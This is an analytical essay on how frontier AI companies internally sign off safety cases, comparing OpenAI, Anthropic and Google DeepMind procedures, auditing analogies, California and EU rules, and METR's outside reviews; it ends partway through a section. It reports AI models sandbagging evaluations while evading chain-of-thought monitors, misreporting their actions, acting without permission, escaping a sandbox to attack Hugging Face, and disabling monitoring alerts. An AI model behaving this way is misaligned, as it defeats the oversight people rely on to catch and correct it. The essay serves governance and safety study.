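# How credible internal sign-off on AI safety cases is, and what independence requires

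## What is signed, who signs it, and what independence means

The companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, largely decide for themselves whether a new model is safe enough to train further, use in-house or release. Employees write down why they think it is, other employees check the reasoning, and an executive says yes or no. In late September 2026, six American companies pledged to also work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the pledge is voluntary and no government regulation backs it for now. These decisions therefore still depend mostly on internal sign-off.

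The fullest form of such a write-up is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have written them for decades, in Britain's nuclear industry since 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: an objective that defines what counts as safe enough, arguments that the system meets it, evidence for those arguments, and a scope that limits the claim to particular conditions, such as who gets access to the model. The reader starts by assuming the system is unsafe, and the writers of the safety case must persuade the reader otherwise. A list of completed tests is not a safety case, because it lacks an argument that passing those tests makes the system safe.

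A risk report is a looser document, a developer's published assessment of the risks from its models, and may contain all or part of a safety case. Full safety cases remain mostly an ambition in AI. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star". For now, the company wants structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. Some safety engineers think the AI field has adopted the name but left out much of the method. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI developers tend to write the case only when the model is ready to ship. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of choices its engineers made throughout its design, and that flight tests are only one step in showing that it is safe.

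### Four acts in one release

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September 2026 that the company's model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, the model could find unknown security holes and work out how to exploit them, even in well-defended systems, without a human directing each step. The level comes from the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's rulebook for severe risks, under which an internal group advises and the company's leadership approves or rejects its recommendations. OpenAI released the model two days after the announcement.

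OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published that day, reported mixed findings. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. But Astra was also better at controlling its written chain of thought, which OpenAI's monitors read for signs of trouble. When testers pushed it to evade those monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected. The overview does not name the person who weighed these findings and decided to go ahead.

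In its simplest form, sign-off means that a team gives a safety case to a decision-maker, who signs it. Buhl and colleagues divide the process into three stages: a developer produces the case, someone reviews it, and a decision-maker acts on it. The first stage is better split in two, because the people who write the argument often did not run the tests. The process then has four steps: supplying the data, writing the argument, reviewing it, and accepting the remaining risk. Any one of these can fail even when the others are done well.

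The data behind a sign-off can be wrong even when nobody lies. For a 2025 risk report, Anthropic's staff had to establish whether training might have taught the company's models to leave incriminating things out of their visible reasoning. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* records Anthropic's admission of "internal miscommunications" on this point. The miscommunications became clear only when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked questions. An honest author who relied on a colleague's mistaken belief would have signed something false.

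An argument can fail even if its data are perfect. When METR reviewed Anthropic's reasoning about the automation of AI research, it doubted the survey evidence because its own research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up AI research substantially well before automating it fully, an omission that better surveys would not fix.

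Even a sound argument becomes less certain as more claims have to hold. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a small fragment of a safety case with seven components, all of which must hold. To be 95% sure of the whole fragment, one must be 99.3% sure of each component. The two usual methods agree on this, since multiplying the seven confidences gives 0.993⁷, or about 0.95, and adding seven doubts of 0.7% gives a total doubt of about 5%. Few judgements about what strangers will do with a new model deserve 99.3% confidence, and even at that level, a case with fifty such components would reach only about 70%. The calculation assumes that the components are independent and that no claim is supported by a second line of argument, so a well-built case could do better.

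Review probably fails most often by becoming a formality. Feakins and colleagues use the safety engineers' term "paper safety" for cases that merely confirm what everyone had already decided. Barrett and colleagues want people, including some from outside the company, whose explicit job is to find flaws in the case, because developers inevitably have blind spots about their own systems.

The last act, accepting the remaining risk, differs in kind from the other three because someone has to choose how much risk is acceptable, and no test can show that the choice is right. For illustration, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a chance of at least one in ten million per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Barrett and colleagues note that the executives who make such choices may have limited technical background. Whoever writes a safety case may also be less comfortable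 with the risk than the person who accepts it. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI published with its major launches, has since resigned, saying that AI companies are not nearly careful enough. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* reproduces his complaint, which is about the companies' culture and so does not prove that he opposed any particular release.

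### What a signature vouches for

Someone who signs a safety document may be vouching that the data are true, that the argument holds, or that the risk is acceptable. An attestation is a formal statement that a fact is true or a requirement is met, made by someone who is accountable for that statement. An internal attestation is made by the organisation's own staff. Sign-off is the decision by a named person or body that a safety case is good enough to proceed on. An engineer can attest that a test ran on the final version of the model without having a view on whether the company should release it, which is a matter for sign-off.

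Problems arise when readers mistake one kind of signature for another. This happens most often through data reliance, where a reviewer bases an opinion on figures that someone else has certified, often an employee of the organisation under review. For its review of the 2025 report, METR (2025) asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on and wanted the company to confirm. The request was sensible, but it means that a reader who trusts METR's opinion is also trusting Anthropic's answers, which METR could not publish at the time. METR's later *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) judges the adequacy of the information and the rigour of the analysis under separate headings, which makes it easier to see what METR's opinion covers.

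Barrett and colleagues distinguish the level of safety claimed for a system from how much confidence the argument for that claim deserves. A team could claim that its model poses no cyber risk at all, or that the chance of damage above some number of billions is at most some percentage. The second claim makes the model sound less safe but may well deserve more confidence. A decision-maker needs to know both the level of safety claimed and how much confidence the argument deserves, and a signature alone doesn't provide this information.

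### Independence, objectivity and competence

Auditors in many trades classify reviews by who does them. In a first-party review, an organisation checks its own work, as an AI company's internal safety team does. In a second-party review, the reviewer has a stake as a user, typically as a customer, such as a bank testing a model before buying access. In a third-party review, the reviewer has no stake as maker or user, and METR is meant to fill this role. People discussing AI often use "third-party" to mean only "from outside the company", though many outsiders have a stake.

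Independence is freedom from ties of pay, command, career or authorship that could bias a checker's judgement. Objectivity is unbiased judgement. A scrupulous employee can be objective without being independent, and a consultant with no such ties can still be prejudiced. Competence is also separate, since a retired judge might be wholly independent of OpenAI and have no idea what to ask about reinforcement learning. Rules tend to focus on independence because people can inspect contracts and reporting lines but not a state of mind. Some professions also grade independence formally.

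Several ties can compromise a reviewer's independence. The most obvious is authorship, since people who check their own argument tend to find it convincing. A reviewer whose boss wants the launch also has a reason to keep the review short. Pay can influence employees through salaries and bonuses, and outsiders through fees. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn of assessors who come to depend on regular contracts from one AI company, and recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts. Equity is a particular problem in AI because some of the people competent to assess a frontier model used to work for its developer, and they usually have to wait before they can sell their shares. Career ties include hopes for the future as well as past jobs, because an assessor may want to work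 at the company she is assessing.

The sixth tie is reliance on the company for information, which affects outsiders more than insiders. An employee with access to the training records can check them directly, while an outside evaluator has to ask the company for information and may not know what to ask for.

A reviewer can be independent in one respect but not in others, as the two reviews of a 2025 Anthropic report show. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's models posed a very low, though not fully negligible, risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Two other Anthropic employees wrote an internal review, and METR wrote an outside one. The internal reviewers had not written the report, but they worked for the same company as the people who had. METR answered to nobody at Anthropic but worked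 largely from what Anthropic gave it.

More than 100 researchers and practitioners have signed AI Evaluator Forum's letter on outside evaluators, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have full editorial control, no ownership or governance by AI companies, no other significant business with them, and no reward that depends on the findings. These conditions deal with equity and pay. For information, the signatories ask evaluators to disclose the nature of their access, which lets readers take the tie to the company into account but doesn't remove it.

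### Why companies sign for themselves

The best reason to accept an internal signature despite those ties is that insiders know more. Buhl and colleagues argue that AI expertise is concentrated in the companies, that developers have more information about their systems and get it earlier, and that some of what they know is tacit and hard to convey even where rules require them to share it. Much of the evidence is also confidential, and some of it would be dangerous to publish, such as the details of how a model gets around its safeguards.

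Insiders can also act faster than outsiders. Someone on the training team can stop a run the same afternoon a problem appears. Release is only the last of several decisions about a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from sandboxed research to use by employees, and another before it goes to customers. An outsider who arrives two weeks before launch has missed most of these decisions.

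Internal review sometimes stops a release. In late September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers found that the model was less honest than its predecessor in telling users what it had done, and more inclined to push ahead without permission. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, relays the *Wall Street Journal*'s account and credits OpenAI for the decision. He also reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, described it as the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. The case is weaker evidence than it first appears, because a model that misleads its users is a bad product and OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to drop it as well as a safety one. A harder test would be whether a company holds back a model that customers would love but its safety team distrusts.

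### The comparison with reserves

Other industries have long used signatures of this sort, and statements about company reserves are a good example. An oil company tells investors how much oil it can recover from the ground. An insurer sets aside money for claims on policies it has already sold, including claims that nobody has made yet. The issuer of a stablecoin, a digital token that it promises to redeem at a fixed price, usually one dollar, states what assets it holds to keep that promise. In each case, outsiders cannot easily see what the figure describes, the company's own staff or people it pays produce the figure, and investors, policyholders or token holders act on it. The company also tends to benefit when the figure looks healthy.

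A safety case is much more like an estimate of oil or insurance reserves than a stablecoin issuer's list of assets. Two competent people with the same data can honestly disagree about how large oil or insurance reserves are. Whether a stablecoin issuer holds the assets it lists is mostly a question of fact, which a bank can confirm.

The comparison with reserves fails because a wrong safety judgement may never come to light. Errors in reserves usually do, though it may take years. The wells run dry early, claims exceed the provision, or token holders ask for their dollars and the issuer cannot pay. People can then score the estimator and adjust their trust. But if a company releases a model that has a one in ten chance of causing a disaster, nine times in ten nothing happens and the sign-off appears sound. An AI company's signers can therefore build up a long clean record that is little evidence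 of how well they judge rare disasters.

### What kinds of evidence there are

The best evidence would be a long record of AI safety judgements and what followed each one. No such record exists, so the evidence has to come from several other sources.

The companies' own documents show who approves what and under which procedure, but not how hard anyone argued over a decision. Outside rechecks are the most direct evidence because they catch particular errors in particular assessments. However, there are few of them, and the reviewers mostly saw what the companies let them see. Economic theory describes when a statement from an interested party deserves belief, but it can't establish whether a given company meets those conditions. Experiments and statistical records from trades such as auditing measure how much dependence biases a checker's findings. Applying those numbers to AI means assuming,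 without proof, that the effect is similar there.

Inquiries into failed sign-off reconstruct who knew what and who kept quiet in more detail than any other source. They cannot be used to estimate a failure rate, because sign-offs that went well rarely lead to an inquiry. Written rules from other fields record what regulators and professions decided to require, often after a scandal. These rules are some evidence of what they thought had gone wrong, but much weaker evidence that the remedy works.

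Finally, the terms for embedded evaluators show what these evaluators may see and publish. Embedded evaluators are members of outside organisations who work inside an AI company with access to its systems or staff. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they try to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims and report publicly. The arrangements began only in September 2026, so it is too early to know whether an evaluator's finding will ever stop a launch.

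## How AI companies sign off their own safety cases

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published rules for internal sign-off. The rules differ in how clearly they identify who reviews and decides, and in what a reviewer who disagrees can do.

### OpenAI's advisers and managers

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff write a Capabilities Report, which assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous ability, and a Safeguards Report, which covers the design of the protections and the evidence that they work. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders, reviews both reports and judges the remaining risk. It may then recommend approving the release, testing further or strengthening the protections, but management makes the final decision.

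The group's advice isn't binding. OpenAI's framework gives the board's Safety and Security Committee "oversight of these decisions". An appendix allows the board to reverse a decision, and OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. But management can proceed without the committee's approval, so a release goes ahead by default if the directors hear nothing alarming, or hear it late.

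Management also has some control over the standard it must meet. The 2025 update allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The announcement is the most useful of these conditions because outsiders can check whether it happened, while the others depend on the judgement of the company that wants the adjustment.

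A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, describes how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It covers foreseeable risks of severe harm, including a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. If the remaining risk is acceptable, a model "may be approved" for further development, internal use or release. OpenAI doesn't say in this document who gives that approval, and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how it governs releases.

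OpenAI promises to write down why it considers the risk acceptable and to include the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. This is a good rule because a manager who has written "this holds only while our monitoring works" will find it harder to carry on as before when the monitoring breaks. The Safety Advisory Group and outside experts inform the justification, though only "as available and appropriate". OpenAI does not explicitly promise to publish the full justification, but it promises a report on each covered model and says it also publishes details in the system cards that accompany launches.

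Those reports can go out of date. For its most capable models, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the report, but it can skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. The exception saves staff from revising a report on a model that is about to be replaced. It could also apply often, because OpenAI's releases can be close together. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, and the company planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October.

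The advisers have an even looser role in the safety reviews between research, internal use and release. In its post of 18 November 2026, OpenAI writes that the resulting decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee. Under the post, a review must therefore take place, but the advisers don't have to see it.

A company that trains and tests models constantly makes many small decisions, and an advisory group that had to consider all of them would soon stop reading carefully. That is an innocent reason to send the group only the serious cases, but whoever decides which cases are serious can keep a decision away from the advisers without overruling them. A firmer rule would list the decisions that must go to the group, such as the first internal use of any model more capable than the last.

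The arrangements were also changing during 2026. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI said in August it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. It matters which account is right, because an approval chain can look the same on paper after the people who supplied its evidence have moved elsewhere.

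### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI proposed the most demanding procedure in September 2026, for frontier reinforcement learning runs. Much of this work was prompted by an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The public had no access to the models involved, so waiting until release would have been too late.

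*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜, in Chinese) gives the fullest account of OpenAI's sign-off procedure. The training team first writes a safety case, which must cover how the run shapes the model's behaviour, how the sandbox contains the model and how monitors watch it. A colleague then writes a dissent that looks for flaws in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team must respond. Finally, the case goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run.

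The individual veto is a much stronger check than the right to advise, because the head of safety's objection is enough to stop the run. Under the release procedure, management can hear the objection and proceed anyway.

The vetoes add more protection when the reviewers think differently from one another. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three reviewers has a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%. If all three rely on the same summary from the same team, the chance could stay close to 30%. Senior colleagues at one company, who share a launch schedule and many assumptions, probably fall in between. The dissent helps because it gives them a second document, written by someone whose task was to disagree.

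Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's reviewers are all at about the same level of management, and would like the board and members of the technical staff to have vetoes too. He also worries about safety cases that work by enumeration, which can miss an important risk that the team hasn't thought of. He doubts that the full list of measures would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

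Under OpenAI's proposal, the senior leader in charge of a run would also answer directly for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this would count in performance reviews. That should make leaders care about the quality of the argument, but it could also give them a reason to play down an incident, since reporting one may lead to a poor review. Other parts of the proposal would reduce that temptation. OpenAI wants tamper-proof records of what its agents do, and wants a run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. It also wants to give the Safety and Security Committee access to the safety case, and auditors enough access to check it.

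According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment. OpenAI calls them initial and expects to revise them. It was already putting them into practice internally when it published them, and by 18 November it was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the outside evaluators who joined OpenAI that month are meant to complement these cases.

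### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three companies' policies and found that all three companies said they intended to explore accountability mechanisms, such as oversight by third parties or boards. Companies have since worked out the details differently.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy names its decision-makers more clearly than OpenAI's documents do. Version 2.2, from May 2025, created no advisory group. Staff wrote reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, and internal experts commented on them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for making sure the company follows the policy, then made the decision together. Before going ahead, they had to share it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint some of Anthropic's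 directors. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy around regular risk reports, so version 2.2 shows how the company designed its sign-off process but is not the current policy.

An officer who helps approve a release and also checks that the company followed its policy is partly checking their own work. Version 2.2 partly addressed this problem by letting staff report possible breaches anonymously and requiring board approval for policy changes. Anthropic also published the internal review of its 2025 sabotage report, so readers can see where colleagues disagreed with the report.

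Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to safety cases most directly but is the vaguest about who approves them. Under the February 2025 version, which Google has since updated, a model that had reached a critical capability level could go on general release only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" had found the safety case adequate. The framework gave examples of such bodies, including Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, but didn't specify which one decides, so outsiders can't tell whose judgement a given release rests on. Google already has committees for product risk and may have good reasons to send different models to different ones.

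| Company and decision | Author | Reviewer | Decider | Who can overrule | What the company publishes | Record of dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, release | Staff, in capabilities and safeguards reports | Safety Advisory Group | Management | Board | Model report and system card | No duty to record it in the *Frontier Governance Framework* |
| OpenAI, training (guidelines of September 2026) | Training team | A colleague who writes a dissent, then senior leaders | Senior leaders | Any one of the senior leaders, by veto | Findings on serious incidents, after the investigation | Written dissent, which the training team must answer |
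| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Staff, in capability and safeguards reports | Internal experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board, through its general powers | Summaries of the reports | Internal comments, and anonymous reports of breaches |
| Google DeepMind, version of February 2025 | Staff | A corporate governance body | The same body | Not specified | Model cards and, for some models, a safety report | No provision |

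### When OpenAI stopped, and when approvals went missing

The best evidence that internal review can stop a release is still that OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra because it misled users and acted without permission. In a *Wall Street Journal* interview that Mowshowitz quotes, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, also said the model sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

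No outsider had to force the decision, and a company determined to ship could have described both faults as things to fix in the next update. But OpenAI gave up only one release and preserved most of its investment, because it kept the base model, which it hopes to train further and expects to use for future versions of GPT-6.

OpenAI also paused internal work, which no customer would have noticed. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on 20 September 2026 a research model in training exploited a misconfigured part of the network and gained limited access to the internet. The company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a "control room" that can cut off further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop order. An 11-day halt is expensive for a company racing its competitors, and no faulty product had prompted it. But the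 halt came after containment had failed, and a review that worked as intended would have found the misconfiguration before the run began.

The most troubling account on the other side is older and concerns a joint deployment safety board that OpenAI and Microsoft once ran, which was supposed to approve risky releases in advance. According to Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), Altman told OpenAI's directors at a meeting in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. Hagey also writes that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval, and that OpenAI's independent directors learned of the test from an employee in a hallway, after a long board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it.

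When Toner criticised Altman publicly in 2024, OpenAI's new chair, Bret Taylor, replied that an outside law firm had reviewed the events around Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023 and concluded that concerns about product safety or security were not the reason for the old board's decision. That conclusion about the board's reasons doesn't settle whether the directors had received accurate information about the approvals a year earlier.

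If Hagey's account is right, the joint board itself may have worked well. It approved one feature and had not approved two others, as a review body should be able to do. The failure was in how its decisions were reported to OpenAI's directors. They could not have noticed this failure by reading the procedure, and found out because one of them asked for the paperwork.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made much broader claims when he sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office as calling the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it said, OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta blames an internal culture that puts growth ahead of safety. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered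 the public* (2026) reports that the filing alleges "deficient safety procedures" and misleading statements to the public, and that Bonta counts the attack as one of 80 known incidents.

No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also listed steps the company has taken since July, such as publishing detailed technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

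Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This matters for sign-off because OpenAI relies more heavily on monitoring once a model moves from research to internal use. If a reviewer had approved that move because of the monitors, the approval would have needed review as soon as an agent could disable them. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers this kind of situation in its rule about conditions under which a justification no longer holds, but nothing public shows whether anyone had written this condition down.

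The suit might eventually make such records public, but the state has not obtained them so far. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. Internal emails about who raised what before July would be far better evidence of how sign-off works at OpenAI than any published framework.

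### What the law requires inside the company

Bonta's claims rest on public nuisance and California's unfair competition law, which apply to businesses generally. California also has a law specifically for frontier AI, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). It requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. It must also describe the internal governance practices that ensure all this happens.

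The law leaves the content of those practices to the company. A developer could give the final decision to a single executive with no reviewer and still comply, as long as it disclosed this arrangement and followed it. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group Midas Project, said in Fortune (2026) that the law requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it. His group had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI denies (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

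SB 53 is stronger on honesty and employee protection. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It also protects certain employees who report serious dangers. Large developers must run an anonymous channel for these reports and keep officers and directors informed about them, so an employee's concerns can reach the board without going through a manager who wants to launch.

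Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to assign four kinds of responsibility: overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the whole arrangement works. A company can meet this requirement by giving oversight to a board committee, ownership to executives such as the head of research, monitoring to an executive who doesn't run research or product development, and assurance to someone like a chief audit executive, supported by an internal audit team.

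Separating the owner from the monitor is the most important part of this scheme, because the person checking a model then does not report to the person building it. However, the Code lets the scheme vary with the size of the risks and the structure of the organisation, so companies can argue that some other arrangement suits them better.

OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the public summary of how it meets the Code. The summary gives oversight in Europe to the board of its Irish subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, and refers to legal and compliance reviews. It names no chief audit executive and no internal audit team for safety, though the full version might. The legal department oversees changes to the framework and decides which updates are necessary. Lawyers are a sensible choice for deciding whether a text still meets the law, but they are less obviously the right people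 to notice that a safeguard has stopped working.

The Code also addresses whether employees feel able to object. Its signs of a healthy risk culture include open challenge to decisions about risk, enough independence for the staff who assess risk, and anonymous surveys in which employees say they are comfortable raising concerns. Such surveys are crude, but they measure how free employees feel to object, which an approval chart does not show.

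### An audit team that reports to the board

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, first published in 2023, Jonas Schuett argues for going further. Internal auditors in banks and other large companies examine whether their firm's controls work and report to the board, usually through its audit committee. The chief audit executive, who leads them, is an employee, but ideally the board decides whether to hire or dismiss her, so that management can't end an awkward inquiry by replacing her.

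While the safety team asks whether a model is dangerous, an internal auditor would ask whether the team had tested the version that the company released, whether anyone had answered the dissent, and whether the directors had heard what the reviewers actually concluded. In Hagey's story about the joint safety board, an auditor could have caught the discrepancy in an afternoon by comparing the approvals that management reported with the approvals on file. Schuett adds that an audit team could give whistleblowers a place to report concerns.

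Few people understand both auditing and reinforcement learning. The usual way to fill such a gap is to combine permanent employees, who know the company, with outside specialists, who join for particular reviews and have less reason to worry about their standing among colleagues. Access could also vary by task. Everyone on the team would need the approval records and minutes, but only a few would need unreleased models or the details of a biological hazard. Tiered access would weaken the usual objection that wider scrutiny means more leaks, provided that management doesn't decide who belongs in which tier.

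Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on whether the people involved are good enough to spot a bad practice. It mostly removes the ties of command and authorship but not the tie of pay, since a chief audit executive would still draw a salary from the company and might own its shares. It still seems worth the cost of a few salaries, particularly at companies whose directors otherwise depend on management for nearly everything they know.

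### Whether anyone was free to say no

A published framework can show who should decide and what they should have read, but most of what the public knows about how those people actually behave comes from former staff. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, said the company "springs from one launch to the next" without the care he thought necessary. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* summarises his argument that AI companies need layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake doesn't end in disaster. He is one witness, and people who resign in protest are not a random sample of staff. But outsiders read the reports he worked on to judge whether a release was safe, and he evidently didn't find the process behind them reassuring.

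Companies could easily publish better evidence. OpenAI could report each year how many times the Safety Advisory Group advised against proceeding and how often management went ahead anyway. Once written dissents are routine, OpenAI could also report how many there were, along with the number of training runs stopped by a veto. It could publish all of this without revealing how the models work. The numbers would need careful interpretation, since a year with no vetoes might mean that every safety case was sound or that nobody wanted to be the first to use one. A few vetoes, including one or two against runs that management badly wanted, would be much easier to interpret.

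## What outside reviewers found when they rechecked AI companies' assessments

Since 2025, outsiders have rechecked several AI companies' safety assessments and published the results. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, usually with access to material the company left out of the public versions. Another team examined a safety case published by Google DeepMind, with almost no help from the company. Both found mistakes or weak arguments that the companies' own staff had let through. METR still kept agreeing with Anthropic that the risk was low, but how reassuring that is depends on how METR reached its view.

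### Testing the answers to a checklist

METR began its first review of this kind on 20 August 2025, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft of its pilot report on sabotage. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the team also received the internal reviewers' draft and samples of data from Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour. Anthropic also shared the evidence it had used to decide that Claude Opus 4, one of the two models covered, fell short of a threshold for dangerous autonomy. The two sides discussed the material in a shared Slack channel for about two months.

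METR still could not check everything, so it drew up an assurance checklist similar to one it had used with OpenAI when evaluating GPT-5. Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm each assumption on the list and briefly explain its answers. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly lower its scores on dangerous abilities. Another was that METR's access to the model was good enough to get roughly the best performance Anthropic had seen internally. The broadest was that Anthropic had not withheld anything its researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model could be. That one is hard to answer even in good faith, because whoever fills in the form has to know what every relevant colleague knows.

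Financial auditors collect a similar document from management, called a written representation, but they use it to support other evidence, not replace it. METR also looked for other evidence. It asked Anthropic to make the checklist available to employees so that anyone who knew of an error could object. It then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers and compare their accounts with the company's. Anthropic agreed and advertised for volunteers on Slack, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By the time the review came out, METR had interviewed one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

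One interview provides very little evidence. If one in ten of the relevant employees knows that an answer on the checklist is wrong, interviewing one at random has a 10% chance of reaching someone who knows, while interviewing ten has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Volunteers also aren't a random sample, because people with a complaint might be more eager than their colleagues to come forward, or more afraid to.

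METR found the most important error, the miscommunication over Claude's visible reasoning, just by asking for details. In its first answers to the checklist, Anthropic indicated that its training had put only negligible pressure on that reasoning. When METR asked how much, Anthropic's staff looked into it, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

This seems to me the best example of what an outside reviewer adds, although the reviewer did not find the error alone, because only Anthropic's staff could investigate how they had trained the model. They could have done so at any time, but they believed they already knew the answer, and nobody inside had pressed them on it.

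The review also shows how much a report can change before publication. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version lists three and nine. METR called an issue significant if it created real uncertainty about a claim but did not affect the report's main conclusion. Some of the final issues were new, and Anthropic had addressed some of the earlier ones in conversation or in writing, so the drop from six to three does not mean that it simply fixed three issues. METR was also reading drafts, so Anthropic might have caught some of the problems without help. Still, readers who compare only the two published documents will underestimate how many problems the drafts had.

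Two of the three remaining issues concerned how much Anthropic's tests could show about the model's goals. The third was that Anthropic had judged certain kinds of sabotage too complex for the model without making clear how it reached that judgement. METR still agreed that the risk was low, partly for reasons that depended little on the disputed arguments, such as its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

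METR took a good deal on trust. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor, and a company determined to game the review could probably have succeeded. METR could judge the redactions better because it had read the report with and without them. It said that they were small, that Anthropic had marked them all, and that the company's reasons for them were justified on balance. Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement, and made no changes.

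### Sixteen employees and a missing answer

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report contained a mistake involving only sixteen people. The company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. It reasoned that the model could not easily replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and so was not close to automating AI research. Because Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for other fields, it took the risk to be low in those fields too.

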